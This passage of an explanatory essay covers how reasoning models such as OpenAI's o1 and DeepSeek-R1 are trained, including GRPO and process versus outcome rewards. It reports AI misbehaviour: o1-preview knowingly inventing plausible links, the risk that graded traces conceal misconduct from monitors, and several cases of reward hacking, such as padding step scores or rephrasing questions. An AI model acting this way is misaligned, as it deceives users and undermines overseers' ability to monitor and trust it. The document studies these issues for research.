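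Backtracking also fits badly with the way OpenAI scored solutions in 2023. Lightman recalled traces in which the model wrote "Wait, this is wrong" and looked for a better path. Suppose a model solving the marble problem crosses out the 6s, notices that this is invalid, and then correctly divides 16 and 64 by 16. The PRM in the earlier example gave the first three steps a combined score of 0.37, and multiplying by the probability that the correction is right can't raise that score. A program that checks the answer would give the same solution full marks. Developers could design a step reward that gives credit for recovering from errors, so this is an argument only against this scoring rule. Still, it suggests why a method that tolerates mistakes along the way might suit a model that thinks at length.

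### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning and left it ungraded

People using o1 in ChatGPT saw a separate model's summary of the reasoning trace. OpenAI said it had hidden the original trace after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. Brown told Sequoia Capital that he didn't think the decision was contentious, and compared it with keeping a leading model's weights private. Competitors could presumably have trained their own models on the raw traces.

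The monitoring argument also explains why OpenAI chose not to train the trace to follow its policies. The company hoped to read traces for signs that a model was manipulating a user. For this to work, OpenAI wrote, the model "must have freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form". If training penalized a model for writing about manipulation, the model might stop writing about it and manipulate people anyway. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) later reported that OpenAI had found this kind of concealment in its own research. But a trace trained without those policies can contain things a company doesn't want its customers to read, which gave OpenAI another reason to hide it.

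In 2023 OpenAI had wanted nearly the opposite. Lightman and colleagues had counted it as a safety benefit that process supervision trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans", and had warned that outcome supervision might reward an unaligned process. In 2024 the company accepted that the process might be unaligned and wanted to be able to see it. It now treated the reasoning trace as evidence about the model, and training the trace to win human approval could make that evidence unreliable.

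Both approaches depend on the trace reflecting how the model reaches its answers. OpenAI called this an open research question in the system card and was wary that traces might not be fully legible and faithful "in the future or even now".

OpenAI still tried monitoring, prompting GPT-4o to look for deception in o1-preview's traces and answers to about 100,000 artificial prompts. GPT-4o flagged 0.8% of the responses. In 0.38% of all cases, the trace contained some evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong. For example, one user asked for more references about brownies. The model noted in its trace that it could not retrieve real web addresses and should "format plausible ones", then gave the user a list of invented links. Nobody could have told from the answer alone whether the model had made a mistake or knowingly invented the links.

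The monitor was 92% accurate on a small set of test cases. It flagged so few responses in the larger trial that it can't have raised many false alarms there, and its errors may have been mostly missed deceptions. The true rate could therefore be higher than 0.8%.

OpenAI's description of o1's reasoning as "unaltered" needs some qualification. Rewarding answers also reshapes the trace, so training altered the reasoning a great deal even if nobody graded the reasoning itself. The September promise covered only policy compliance and user preferences, so rewarding correct algebra in the trace would not have broken it.

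OpenAI's safety training complicates the promise further. *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes training the o-series models with "a combination of process- and outcome-based supervision". OpenAI put the relevant safety policy in a model's prompt and had the model write reasoning traces that referred to the policy. It filtered the results with a reward model, removed the policy from the prompts, and trained the model to imitate the remaining responses, including their reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had access to the policy. So o1 did learn from examples of reasoning about policy compliance, and Uesato and colleagues had counted this general kind of imitation as process supervision.

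OpenAI seems to distinguish between showing a model examples of good reasoning and grading the reasoning it produces by itself. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had put no direct supervision on the traces of its gpt-oss models, "in line with our principles since launching OpenAI o1-preview". Taken literally, this would rule out step rewards for o1-preview too. But OpenAI had also used deliberative alignment on gpt-oss, so "direct supervision" can't cover everything that shapes a trace. The distinction is still useful because training a model to imitate examples doesn't reward it for hiding a thought from a grader. However, the examples make a trace full of references to safety policy weaker evidence of what the model would have written without them.

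OpenAI has kept to the policy, at least as an aim. The 2026 study *reasoning models chain of thought controllability*, by Korbak, Carroll and co-authors including Bowen Baker, restated the company's commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to reasoning traces. Baker had also contributed to the 2023 work on step labels. Also in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

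## DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched it. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and a paper on its training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper also describes R1-Zero, which learned to reason entirely from automatic checks on its answers and their format. R1, which DeepSeek built for users, had several other kinds of training as well. In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement on costs and failed experiments. Both versions explain why DeepSeek decided against step rewards, whereas OpenAI has never said whether o1 used them.

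### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers usually teach it to answer questions by having it imitate good answers, but DeepSeek skipped this stage. The company thought human-written solutions might limit the model, because people often leave out the checking and rethinking that led them to an answer.

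Each prompt contained a problem and an instruction to reason first and then answer, with each part inside its own pair of tags. DeepSeek gave the model no advice on how to reason. A program then calculated two rewards:

- **Accuracy.** In mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, it ran the model's code on test cases.
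- **Format.** The model earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags.

Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning made sense. DeepSeek's reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time, and training must have reinforced some bad reasoning that happened to end in the right letter. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. A program that only compares final answers can't check a proof, because the steps are the result.

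The table shows results on AIME, MATH-500 (the 500 test problems from OpenAI's 2023 study), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and the programming-contest site Codeforces. All scores are for single attempts except in the third column.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME, most common answer of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Codeforces rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero before training | 15.6% | – | – | – | – |
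| R1-Zero after training | 71.0% | 86.7% | 95.9% | 73.3% | 1444 |
| o1, September 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 94.8% | 77.3% | 1843 |
| R1 | 79.8% | – | 97.3% | 71.5% | 2029 |
| o1, December 2024 | 79.2% | – | 96.4% | 75.7% | 2061 |

The *Nature* version reports a higher AIME score for R1-Zero, 77.9%, and an average of 37.8% for human competitors. The gain from 15.6% is very large, though a base model is a weak starting point. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%.

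R1-Zero's reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the model was not directly rewarded for length. Its accuracy on the hardest MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reconsideration, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", and found five to seven times as many by the end. Longer traces contain more of every word, so this increase is weaker evidence of reconsideration than it looks. The timing of "wait" is stronger evidence, since the word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

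In DeepSeek's best-known example, the model has to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the start. The published excerpt ends before the answer, so it doesn't show whether starting again helped.

### The GRPO calculation

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* the year before. For each question q, the model writes a group of G solutions, o₁ to o_G, and each receives a reward r. The advantage of solution i is

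Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

In the earlier case of two correct solutions out of eight, ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a solution has that solution's advantage.

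Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the update depend on how hard the problem is for the model at that point in training:

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets a strong push, and so does a rare failure. When all eight solutions are wrong, no solution is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The formula then divides zero by zero, which developers treat as zero.)

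The full objective limits how far the model can move:

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability of solution i under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The two models can differ because developers may make several updates with one batch of solutions. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a correct solution with an advantage of 1.73 has already become 1.3 times as likely, its term stays at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 even if the solution becomes more likely still. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference with the latest model, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it changed overall.

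GRPO's main advantage in efficiency is that it doesn't need the second network that PPO uses to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text. That network is usually about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek also argued that predicting the reward is almost impossible when traces are long, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written so far. In a test on MATH with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual value of λ, a setting that controls how much PPO relies on the network's predictions. PPO nearly caught up with λ at 1, where it uses the actual final reward and needs the predictions only as a baseline. Long traces full of revisions are also a problem for step graders, as they are under OpenAI's 2023 scoring rule.

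### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this and to make the model useful for more than problems with checkable answers:

1. **Starter examples.** DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept readable traces with correct answers. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3-Base then learned to imitate these examples.
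2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This worked as it had for R1-Zero, with an added reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language.
3. **More imitation.** The partly trained model wrote many new solutions. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 with correct answers, discarding traces that mixed languages or were otherwise hard to read, and added 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and translation. It then trained the base model again on all 800,000.
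4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Programs still checked answers to reasoning problems. For general requests, DeepSeek used reward models trained on ranked responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

R1 was therefore trained mainly, but not purely, on outcomes. Answer checks supplied the reward for reasoning and selected most of the traces that the model imitated. But R1 imitated a lot of worked reasoning, which Uesato and colleagues had counted as process supervision. The language reward also applied directly to the trace, although it measured readability rather than whether each step was correct. When DeepSeek tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek accepted this small loss because users preferred the more readable traces.

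The harmlessness reward matters more for safety than the helpfulness reward. DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but applied the harmlessness reward to the whole response, including the reasoning trace. OpenAI had avoided this kind of training for o1's traces because it could teach a model to hide misbehaviour. DeepSeek accepted that risk, and its papers report no test of whether the traces became less honest.

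The people who edited the starter examples also shaped much of R1's style of reasoning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 often writes "I" because DeepSeek thought users would find this more engaging. DeepSeek warned that the style might lead users to trust the model more than they should, and said that the vivid reasoning mainly reflected DeepSeek's own engineering.

### DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning step rewards

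Both versions of the paper discuss process reward models (PRMs) in a section on unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek gave several reasons for dropping PRMs. All were about engineering, and none concerned the safety arguments that Ought and Anthropic had made for supervising steps.

Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. OpenAI's 2023 solution was to treat each line as a step, which works less well for a trace of several thousand tokens in which the model tries an approach, drops it and returns to it later.

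Even when the steps are clear, a person or a model has to judge them. DeepSeek wrote that labels from models might not be good enough and that human labelling doesn't scale up. In an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, it used 512 solutions per training step for more than 10,000 steps, or over five million solutions. OpenAI's labellers had covered 75,000 solutions, enough for fewer than 150 of those training steps. People wouldn't have to label everything, since a PRM can learn from a sample and score the rest, but the sample would go out of date as the model's reasoning changed. Human labels can also be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* put the error rate in OpenAI's dataset at about 20%, though its source was a comment on the dataset's GitHub page.

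DeepSeek's strongest claim was that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Developers can retrain the PRM as the model finds its weaknesses, but this takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek did not publish a training run in which a model hacked a PRM, but the *Nature* version of the paper shows a model hacking the helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces problems fell.

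That result is good evidence about learned graders but little evidence about grading individual steps, because the helpfulness model judged finished responses. DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome reward models when training R1-Zero, out of the same concern about reward hacking. That concern would not apply to a program that could check steps reliably, but nobody had such a program for free-form reasoning.

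DeepSeek concluded that the benefits of a PRM were limited compared with the extra computation it required, but gave no figures for either. It agreed that PRMs are good at picking the best of several solutions and can help guide a search. It also warned that its failures did not mean the approach could never work.

Tree search, the method many people had suspected was behind o1, also failed. DeepSeek had the model mark separate reasoning steps, used a second network to guide a search through possible continuations, and then trained both networks on the solutions the search found. The number of possible texts grows with length far faster than the number of possible chess games, so DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend from each point, and the model sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions as a result. The network that guided the search was also hard to train, so DeepSeek couldn't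 reproduce the repeated cycle of search and learning that had worked for AlphaGo. DeepSeek still found that search could help a finished model when a good network guided the search.

### The earlier result in favour of step rewards

A year earlier, DeepSeek had found that step rewards worked better. In *DeepSeekMath*, published in February 2024, the company trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model using GRPO, once with a reward at the end of each solution and once with a reward after each step. It reported that step rewards gave "superior performance" on GSM8K and MATH, but showed the results only as curves on a graph, with no scores in the text. The paper also listed better process reward models among the most important directions for future work.

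The two findings are compatible because DeepSeek compared different things. In 2024 both rewards came from learned reward models. The outcome model had learned from answer checks, but its estimate was the reward during training, so the model being trained could exploit its mistakes as well as a PRM's. With R1-Zero, the alternative to a PRM was a program that checked answers, which is much harder to fool. The 2024 result, in which step rewards beat an imperfect outcome grader, doesn't show that they would also beat an almost perfect one.

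DeepSeek had tested answer checks in the 2024 experiments, but only with a simpler algorithm that reinforced every correct solution equally and never penalized a wrong one. GRPO with learned rewards did better, but because it changed both the algorithm and the source of the reward, the comparison can't separate their effects.

The scale also differed. The main *DeepSeekMath* training run limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, and most would have been short derivations with clear steps. The limit in the 32-billion-parameter experiment for R1 was 32,768 tokens. A longer trace makes credit assignment harder, which should favour step rewards, but it also makes the steps harder to define and judge. DeepSeek had already found in 2024 that updating the reward model during training helped, mostly in the first round. These updates are manageable for a small model but much more of a burden at 671 billion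 parameters.

DeepSeek has not published the experiment that would settle the matter, a comparison of step rewards and answer checks for training a large model with long traces. The evidence for its decision is its own account of what it tried. It is reasonable to give that account some weight, because DeepSeek had a working step-reward method and a recent result in the method's favour, and had no obvious reason to abandon it unless answer checking worked at least as well for less effort.

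### How the recipe spread

The central idea had appeared two months before R1 in *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert was its first author. *Tulu 3* used "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards" as a final training stage, in which checkable rewards refined a model that had already learned from examples and human preferences. R1-Zero showed that a model could learn to reason mostly from such rewards.

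In the same week as R1, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described its own reasoning model in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). Moonshot also relied on reinforcement learning, without tree search, PRMs or a second network to predict rewards. Two companies had arrived at much the same simplification at the same time, so it was probably not peculiar to DeepSeek's models or engineers.

Others could copy the method cheaply and without labellers. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. This excludes the cost of the base model and earlier experiments, but anyone could download an open base model for free. One open project, SimpleRL-Zoo, trained Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers and not format. Code-R1 used 12,000 programming problems and 832 training steps. Other groups applied the method to larger models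 and to questions about images.

An outside researcher told Scientific American that R1 had been "quite influential" in the field. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) described verifiable rewards as the dominant way to train large reasoning models after pretraining, and GRPO as the standard algorithm for it.

DeepSeek also trained six smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning, using its 800,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. This method is known as distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME, while a base model of the same size trained directly with R1-Zero's method scored 47.0%. For small models, copying a stronger model's reasoning took less computation and worked better than rewarding answers, though the stronger model had itself learned from answer checks.

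### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it more likely to use those it learned in pretraining. DeepSeek had found signs of the second in 2024. After reinforcement learning, its model's most common answer was correct more often, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in several attempts did not rise. *DeepSeekMath* concluded that the training had made correct solutions more likely without improving "fundamental capabilities".

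Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using open replications of the R1-Zero method. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

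To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model will solve only the first. Training has made the model use rewarded approaches more often and stop trying others that would sometimes have worked.

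Lucky guesses could exaggerate the base models' results. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would be right at least once on about 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the problems it rarely got right. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge clearly. They saw a similar pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. The AIME sample is small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain the result.

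The practical meaning of the result is less clear. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can recognise the right attempt, which is what OpenAI used its PRM for in 2023. Making a rare success reliable therefore improves the model for anyone who uses it. Yue and colleagues also limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time. They thought that larger training runs, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities, and they found that distillation already could.

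DeepSeek's evidence suggests that pretraining matters a lot. It first tried the R1-Zero method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which wrote longer and more repetitive traces without getting better at AIME. The method began to work at 32 billion parameters and above. The *Nature* version adds that the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of written-out reasoning, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. It describes reinforcement learning as selecting and improving good solutions that the base model could already produce. This is a more modest claim than the January paper's, which was that reasoning "naturally emerged". The open projects later got gains from 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so size can't be the only factor, and differences in pretraining data are a likely explanation.

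The dispute also affects the safety argument against outcome training. If training mostly amplifies what a model already does occasionally, a harmful strategy of the kind Stuhlmüller and Byun feared must appear in the model's attempts before training can reinforce it. That requirement offers little protection in a run of five million solutions. A strategy tried once in 100,000 attempts would appear about 50 times, and GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly.

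*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) traces the limit that Yue and colleagues found to the zero-success case in GRPO, where every attempt at a problem fails. Such problems lie just beyond the model's ability, so it would have the most to learn from them. The paper argues that developers can get past this by adding structure, such as a curriculum that leads the model towards problems it could not solve at first, and that a model trained this way can exceed its base model's abilities. On this view, the limit comes partly from how developers choose and order the problems, and they can raise it while still rewarding only correct answers.

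## Automatic step rewards and why answer checking prevailed

A model learns nothing from answer checking when all its attempts at a problem fail, even if some of them contain good steps. Step rewards could make use of those steps. In early 2023 people had to label the steps by hand, but from December researchers found ways to label them automatically. By the time R1 appeared, anyone with an answer key could have trained on step rewards, yet most developers still rewarded answers.

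### Labels from counting right answers

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), whose team included researchers from DeepSeek, defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To label a step, a program cuts the solution off after that step and has a language model, the completer, finish it several times. The program then compares each answer with the answer key. The step's soft label is the fraction of completions that are right, so six out of eight gives 0.75. Its hard label is 1 if any completion is right and 0 if none is. Estimating a probability from random samples like this is called the Monte Carlo method.

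Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight completions per step. They also labelled 160 steps by hand, and hard labels from four completions matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more completions, probably because the completer had more chances to recover from a bad step. If it recovers 10% of the time, at least one completion will be right in 34% of cases with four completions and in 57% with eight.

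The method replaces human work with computation. A solution with 16 steps needs 128 completions if each step gets eight. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced this number with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first mistake. It starts in the middle of a solution that ended in a wrong answer. If any completion from that point reaches the right answer, OmegaPRM treats the steps so far as correct and searches the later ones. If none does, it searches the steps up to that point. It keeps halving the remaining steps in this way, so 16 steps need only four tests, or 32 completions.

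OmegaPRM also stores the completions and searches them for further mistakes. Luo and colleagues at Google got 15 million labels from it, compared with 200,000 from testing every step with the same computing budget. They trained a reward model on 1.5 million of the 15 million, about twice as many labels as OpenAI had collected from people.

Luo and colleagues reported that this raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. But the 51% is for single attempts, while the 69.4% comes from a vote among 64 solutions, weighted by the reward model's scores. An ordinary majority vote reached 67.2%, so the step labels added about two points. A reward model trained on OpenAI's human labels reached 67.6%. The higher score doesn't show that the automatic labels were more accurate, because they came from the model being tested, while OpenAI's labellers had judged solutions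 by GPT-4.

### Usefulness instead of soundness

Once the model has crossed out the 6s in the marble problem, it has already written the correct answer, so all eight completions would presumably be right and the invalid step would get the highest label. A valid step can get a zero if it leads to algebra that the completer can't finish. A person checking the reasoning would mark the first step wrong and the second one right.

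A Monte Carlo label therefore estimates how useful a step is for reaching the rewarded answer. Researchers still call this process supervision, although the original definition excluded feedback that depends on what a step leads to. Monte Carlo labels still help with credit assignment, but most of the safety argument for process supervision no longer applies, because the labels would favour any step that makes the rewarded result more likely, including one that nobody would approve. Google DeepMind's loan agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries when its approval scores came from simulating the rest of the task, which is much the same calculation.

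In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, measured how much the source of the labels matters. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources. The table shows how often each resulting reward model picked a right answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven test sets, and its ProcessBench score, out of 100, for finding the first mistake in a solution.

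| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Right answers, best of 8 | Finding mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, OpenAI data | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding mistakes, even though there were fewer of them. On Qwen's data, Monte Carlo labels were the best for picking right answers but worse than a language model's judgement for finding mistakes. None of the four sets of labels did as well at picking right answers as a majority vote, which got 66.2% right.

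The gap was widest for solutions that reached a right answer by bad reasoning. The reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the mistake in 3.8% of these cases, while the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues reached 53.9% at the same model size by training only on solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and a language model agreed on where the first mistake was. Their final 7-billion-parameter reward model also beat the majority vote, scoring 67.6%.

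Zhang and colleagues found that several published PRMs had drifted towards grading outcomes. When a solution's score is the product or the minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score matters most. In four of the models they examined, more than 40% of solutions had their lowest score on the last step, which usually contains the answer. They blame the habit of tuning PRMs for best-of-N accuracy, which depends only on answers.

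### Training models on step rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested only how well reward models select solutions and find mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues had also used theirs to train the models that write solutions, through PPO with a reward after every step. The table shows the share of problems solved with a single answer.

| Model and test | Before | Trained with an ORM | Trained with automatic step rewards |
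| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step rewards did better in every comparison, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. As in *DeepSeekMath*, however, they were compared with a learned outcome grader, which makes mistakes of its own, rather than with a program that checks answers.

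Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, thought gains this small raised serious doubts about automatic step rewards. They proposed a different kind, and were explicit that it should serve the outcome. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer, they argued, so a step reward shouldn't mainly measure correctness. It should measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of success:

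progress = (chance of success after the step) − (chance of success before it)

Suppose one step raises the chance of reaching a correct answer from 4/8 to 6/8, and another lowers it from 7/8 to 6/8. Both steps would get a Monte Carlo label of 0.75, but their progress is +0.25 and −0.125.

The result depends on which model completes the solutions. If it is the model in training, progress rewards add nothing, because the policy gradient already credits each step with its effect on the expected outcome. If it is a very strong model, it succeeds from almost any step, so most steps get a progress score close to zero. Setlur and colleagues therefore used a separate model, which they call a prover, to complete the solutions, and added its progress scores to the ordinary outcome reward. The prover needs to succeed after some steps and fail after others, and it can be weaker than the model in training.

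This worked well on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their accuracy on MATH was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to match the outcome-only result. With a few dozen attempts, the trained model could also solve some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. This is the best evidence that step rewards can improve training, though the models were small and the rewards no longer measured whether a step was valid.

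Setlur and colleagues also report that when they used a strong prover's raw success rates as the step reward, the model learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. The prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so these useless steps received high rewards.

PRIME (2025) avoids both human labels and completions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers later work too, describes how it derives step rewards during training from outcome labels alone and combines them with the outcome reward. A second language model learns from whether whole solutions were right, and the reward for a step is

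r = β log( π_φ(step | text so far) / π_ref(step | text so far) )

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which adapts the idea to agents, gives the reward in this form. Here π_φ is the second model, π_ref is a reference model, and β sets the scale. A step gets a positive reward if the second model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. This tends to happen when similar steps appeared in successful solutions, so no one has to judge the step itself.

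The evidence on such implicit rewards is mixed. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained reward models of this kind on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and adding step labels brought no further improvement. That could mean outcome labels already contain enough information, or that the method makes poor use of step labels. Zhang and colleagues tested two reward models from PRIME's developers, which picked right answers 61.6% and 62.0% of the time, well below the 66.2% of a majority vote. Both scored about 31 for finding mistakes. These tests may understate the value of such models in training, where PRIME keeps updating the reward model. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several more methods that work without human step labels, such as having a model grade itself.

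Learned step rewards are also easy to exploit. Each step is usually credited with the sum of all later step scores, so a model can raise its reward by repeating any kind of step that its grader overrates. If a line of harmless filler scores 0.9, ten such lines add 9 to the total. PURE, a method that the post-training survey also covers, uses the lowest step score instead of the sum, so adding filler doesn't raise the reward.

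Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, observed this kind of exploitation. When they trained models to maximise a combined PRM score, the score rose but the share of right answers stayed flat. Their remedy uses the PRM only when every attempt at a problem fails, and relies on answer checks otherwise.

Such failures are common for small models. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 0.98⁸ = 85% of groups. Agrawal and colleagues found that models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters made no correct attempt on 42% to 46% of MATH problems and about 80% of problems in a harder collection. One pass of ordinary GRPO training lowered these figures by only two to six percentage points. They report that using the PRM as a fallback raised average accuracy by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one.

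Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Policy Optimization*, addressed the same problem by giving a stronger model a reference solution and asking it to find the first mistake in each failed attempt. An attempt that first goes wrong in the fourth of five steps counts as three-fifths correct, so it earns more credit than one that goes wrong immediately. A right answer earns full credit however the model reached it. Neither this method nor VeriGate would penalise crossing out the 6s, because both grade steps only in failed attempts.

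### When outcome data are enough

These experiments leave open whether outcomes contain too little information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards as solutions get longer.

Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed outcome of each solution, then trains on those estimates. If two solutions pass through the same position and differ only afterwards, any difference in outcome must come from the later steps. Enough overlapping solutions therefore reveal which parts matter. For any policy π, the error in its estimated reward is at most about

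H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions in the data, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage and is large if π often takes steps that are rare in the data. For a fixed error and coverage, the amount of data required by the bound is proportional to the cube of H, so doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many solutions.

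The theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the data cover the steps the trained policy will take. The coverage assumption suits language models poorly. A language model's state is all the text so far, so two long solutions almost never reach the same state, whereas many sequences of moves in a game can lead to the same position. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering individual steps then amounts to covering whole solutions, which can be exponentially harder.

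*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows an exponential gap between outcome feedback and step feedback when a learner gathers its own data. This setting is closer to how developers train reasoning models than the fixed dataset in the theorem. So the mathematics doesn't settle which method should be more efficient for a language model, and R1's success is better evidence that outcome feedback can be enough in practice.

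The assumption about sums also limits what the theorem implies for safety, because the theorem covers answer checks only if right answers are all that anyone wants. If the true step rewards measured sound reasoning, the marble solution would have a lower total than a valid one, but an answer check gives both a 1.

Jia and colleagues also showed that progress, measured with any completer, leads to the same best policy as the outcome reward. The progress scores in a solution add up to its final result minus the chance of success at the start. That starting chance is the same for every solution to a problem, so ranking solutions by total progress gives the same order as ranking them by outcome. Progress rewards can speed up learning, but a perfectly trained model would still do whatever produces the most right answers. Rewarding raw success rates, however, can favour the wrong policy, as with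 the model that kept rephrasing the question.

### Grading work without an answer key

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that Monte Carlo labels require an answer key. The labels are therefore available only where a program could have rewarded the answer directly. For proofs, essays or advice, a person or a model has to judge the work.

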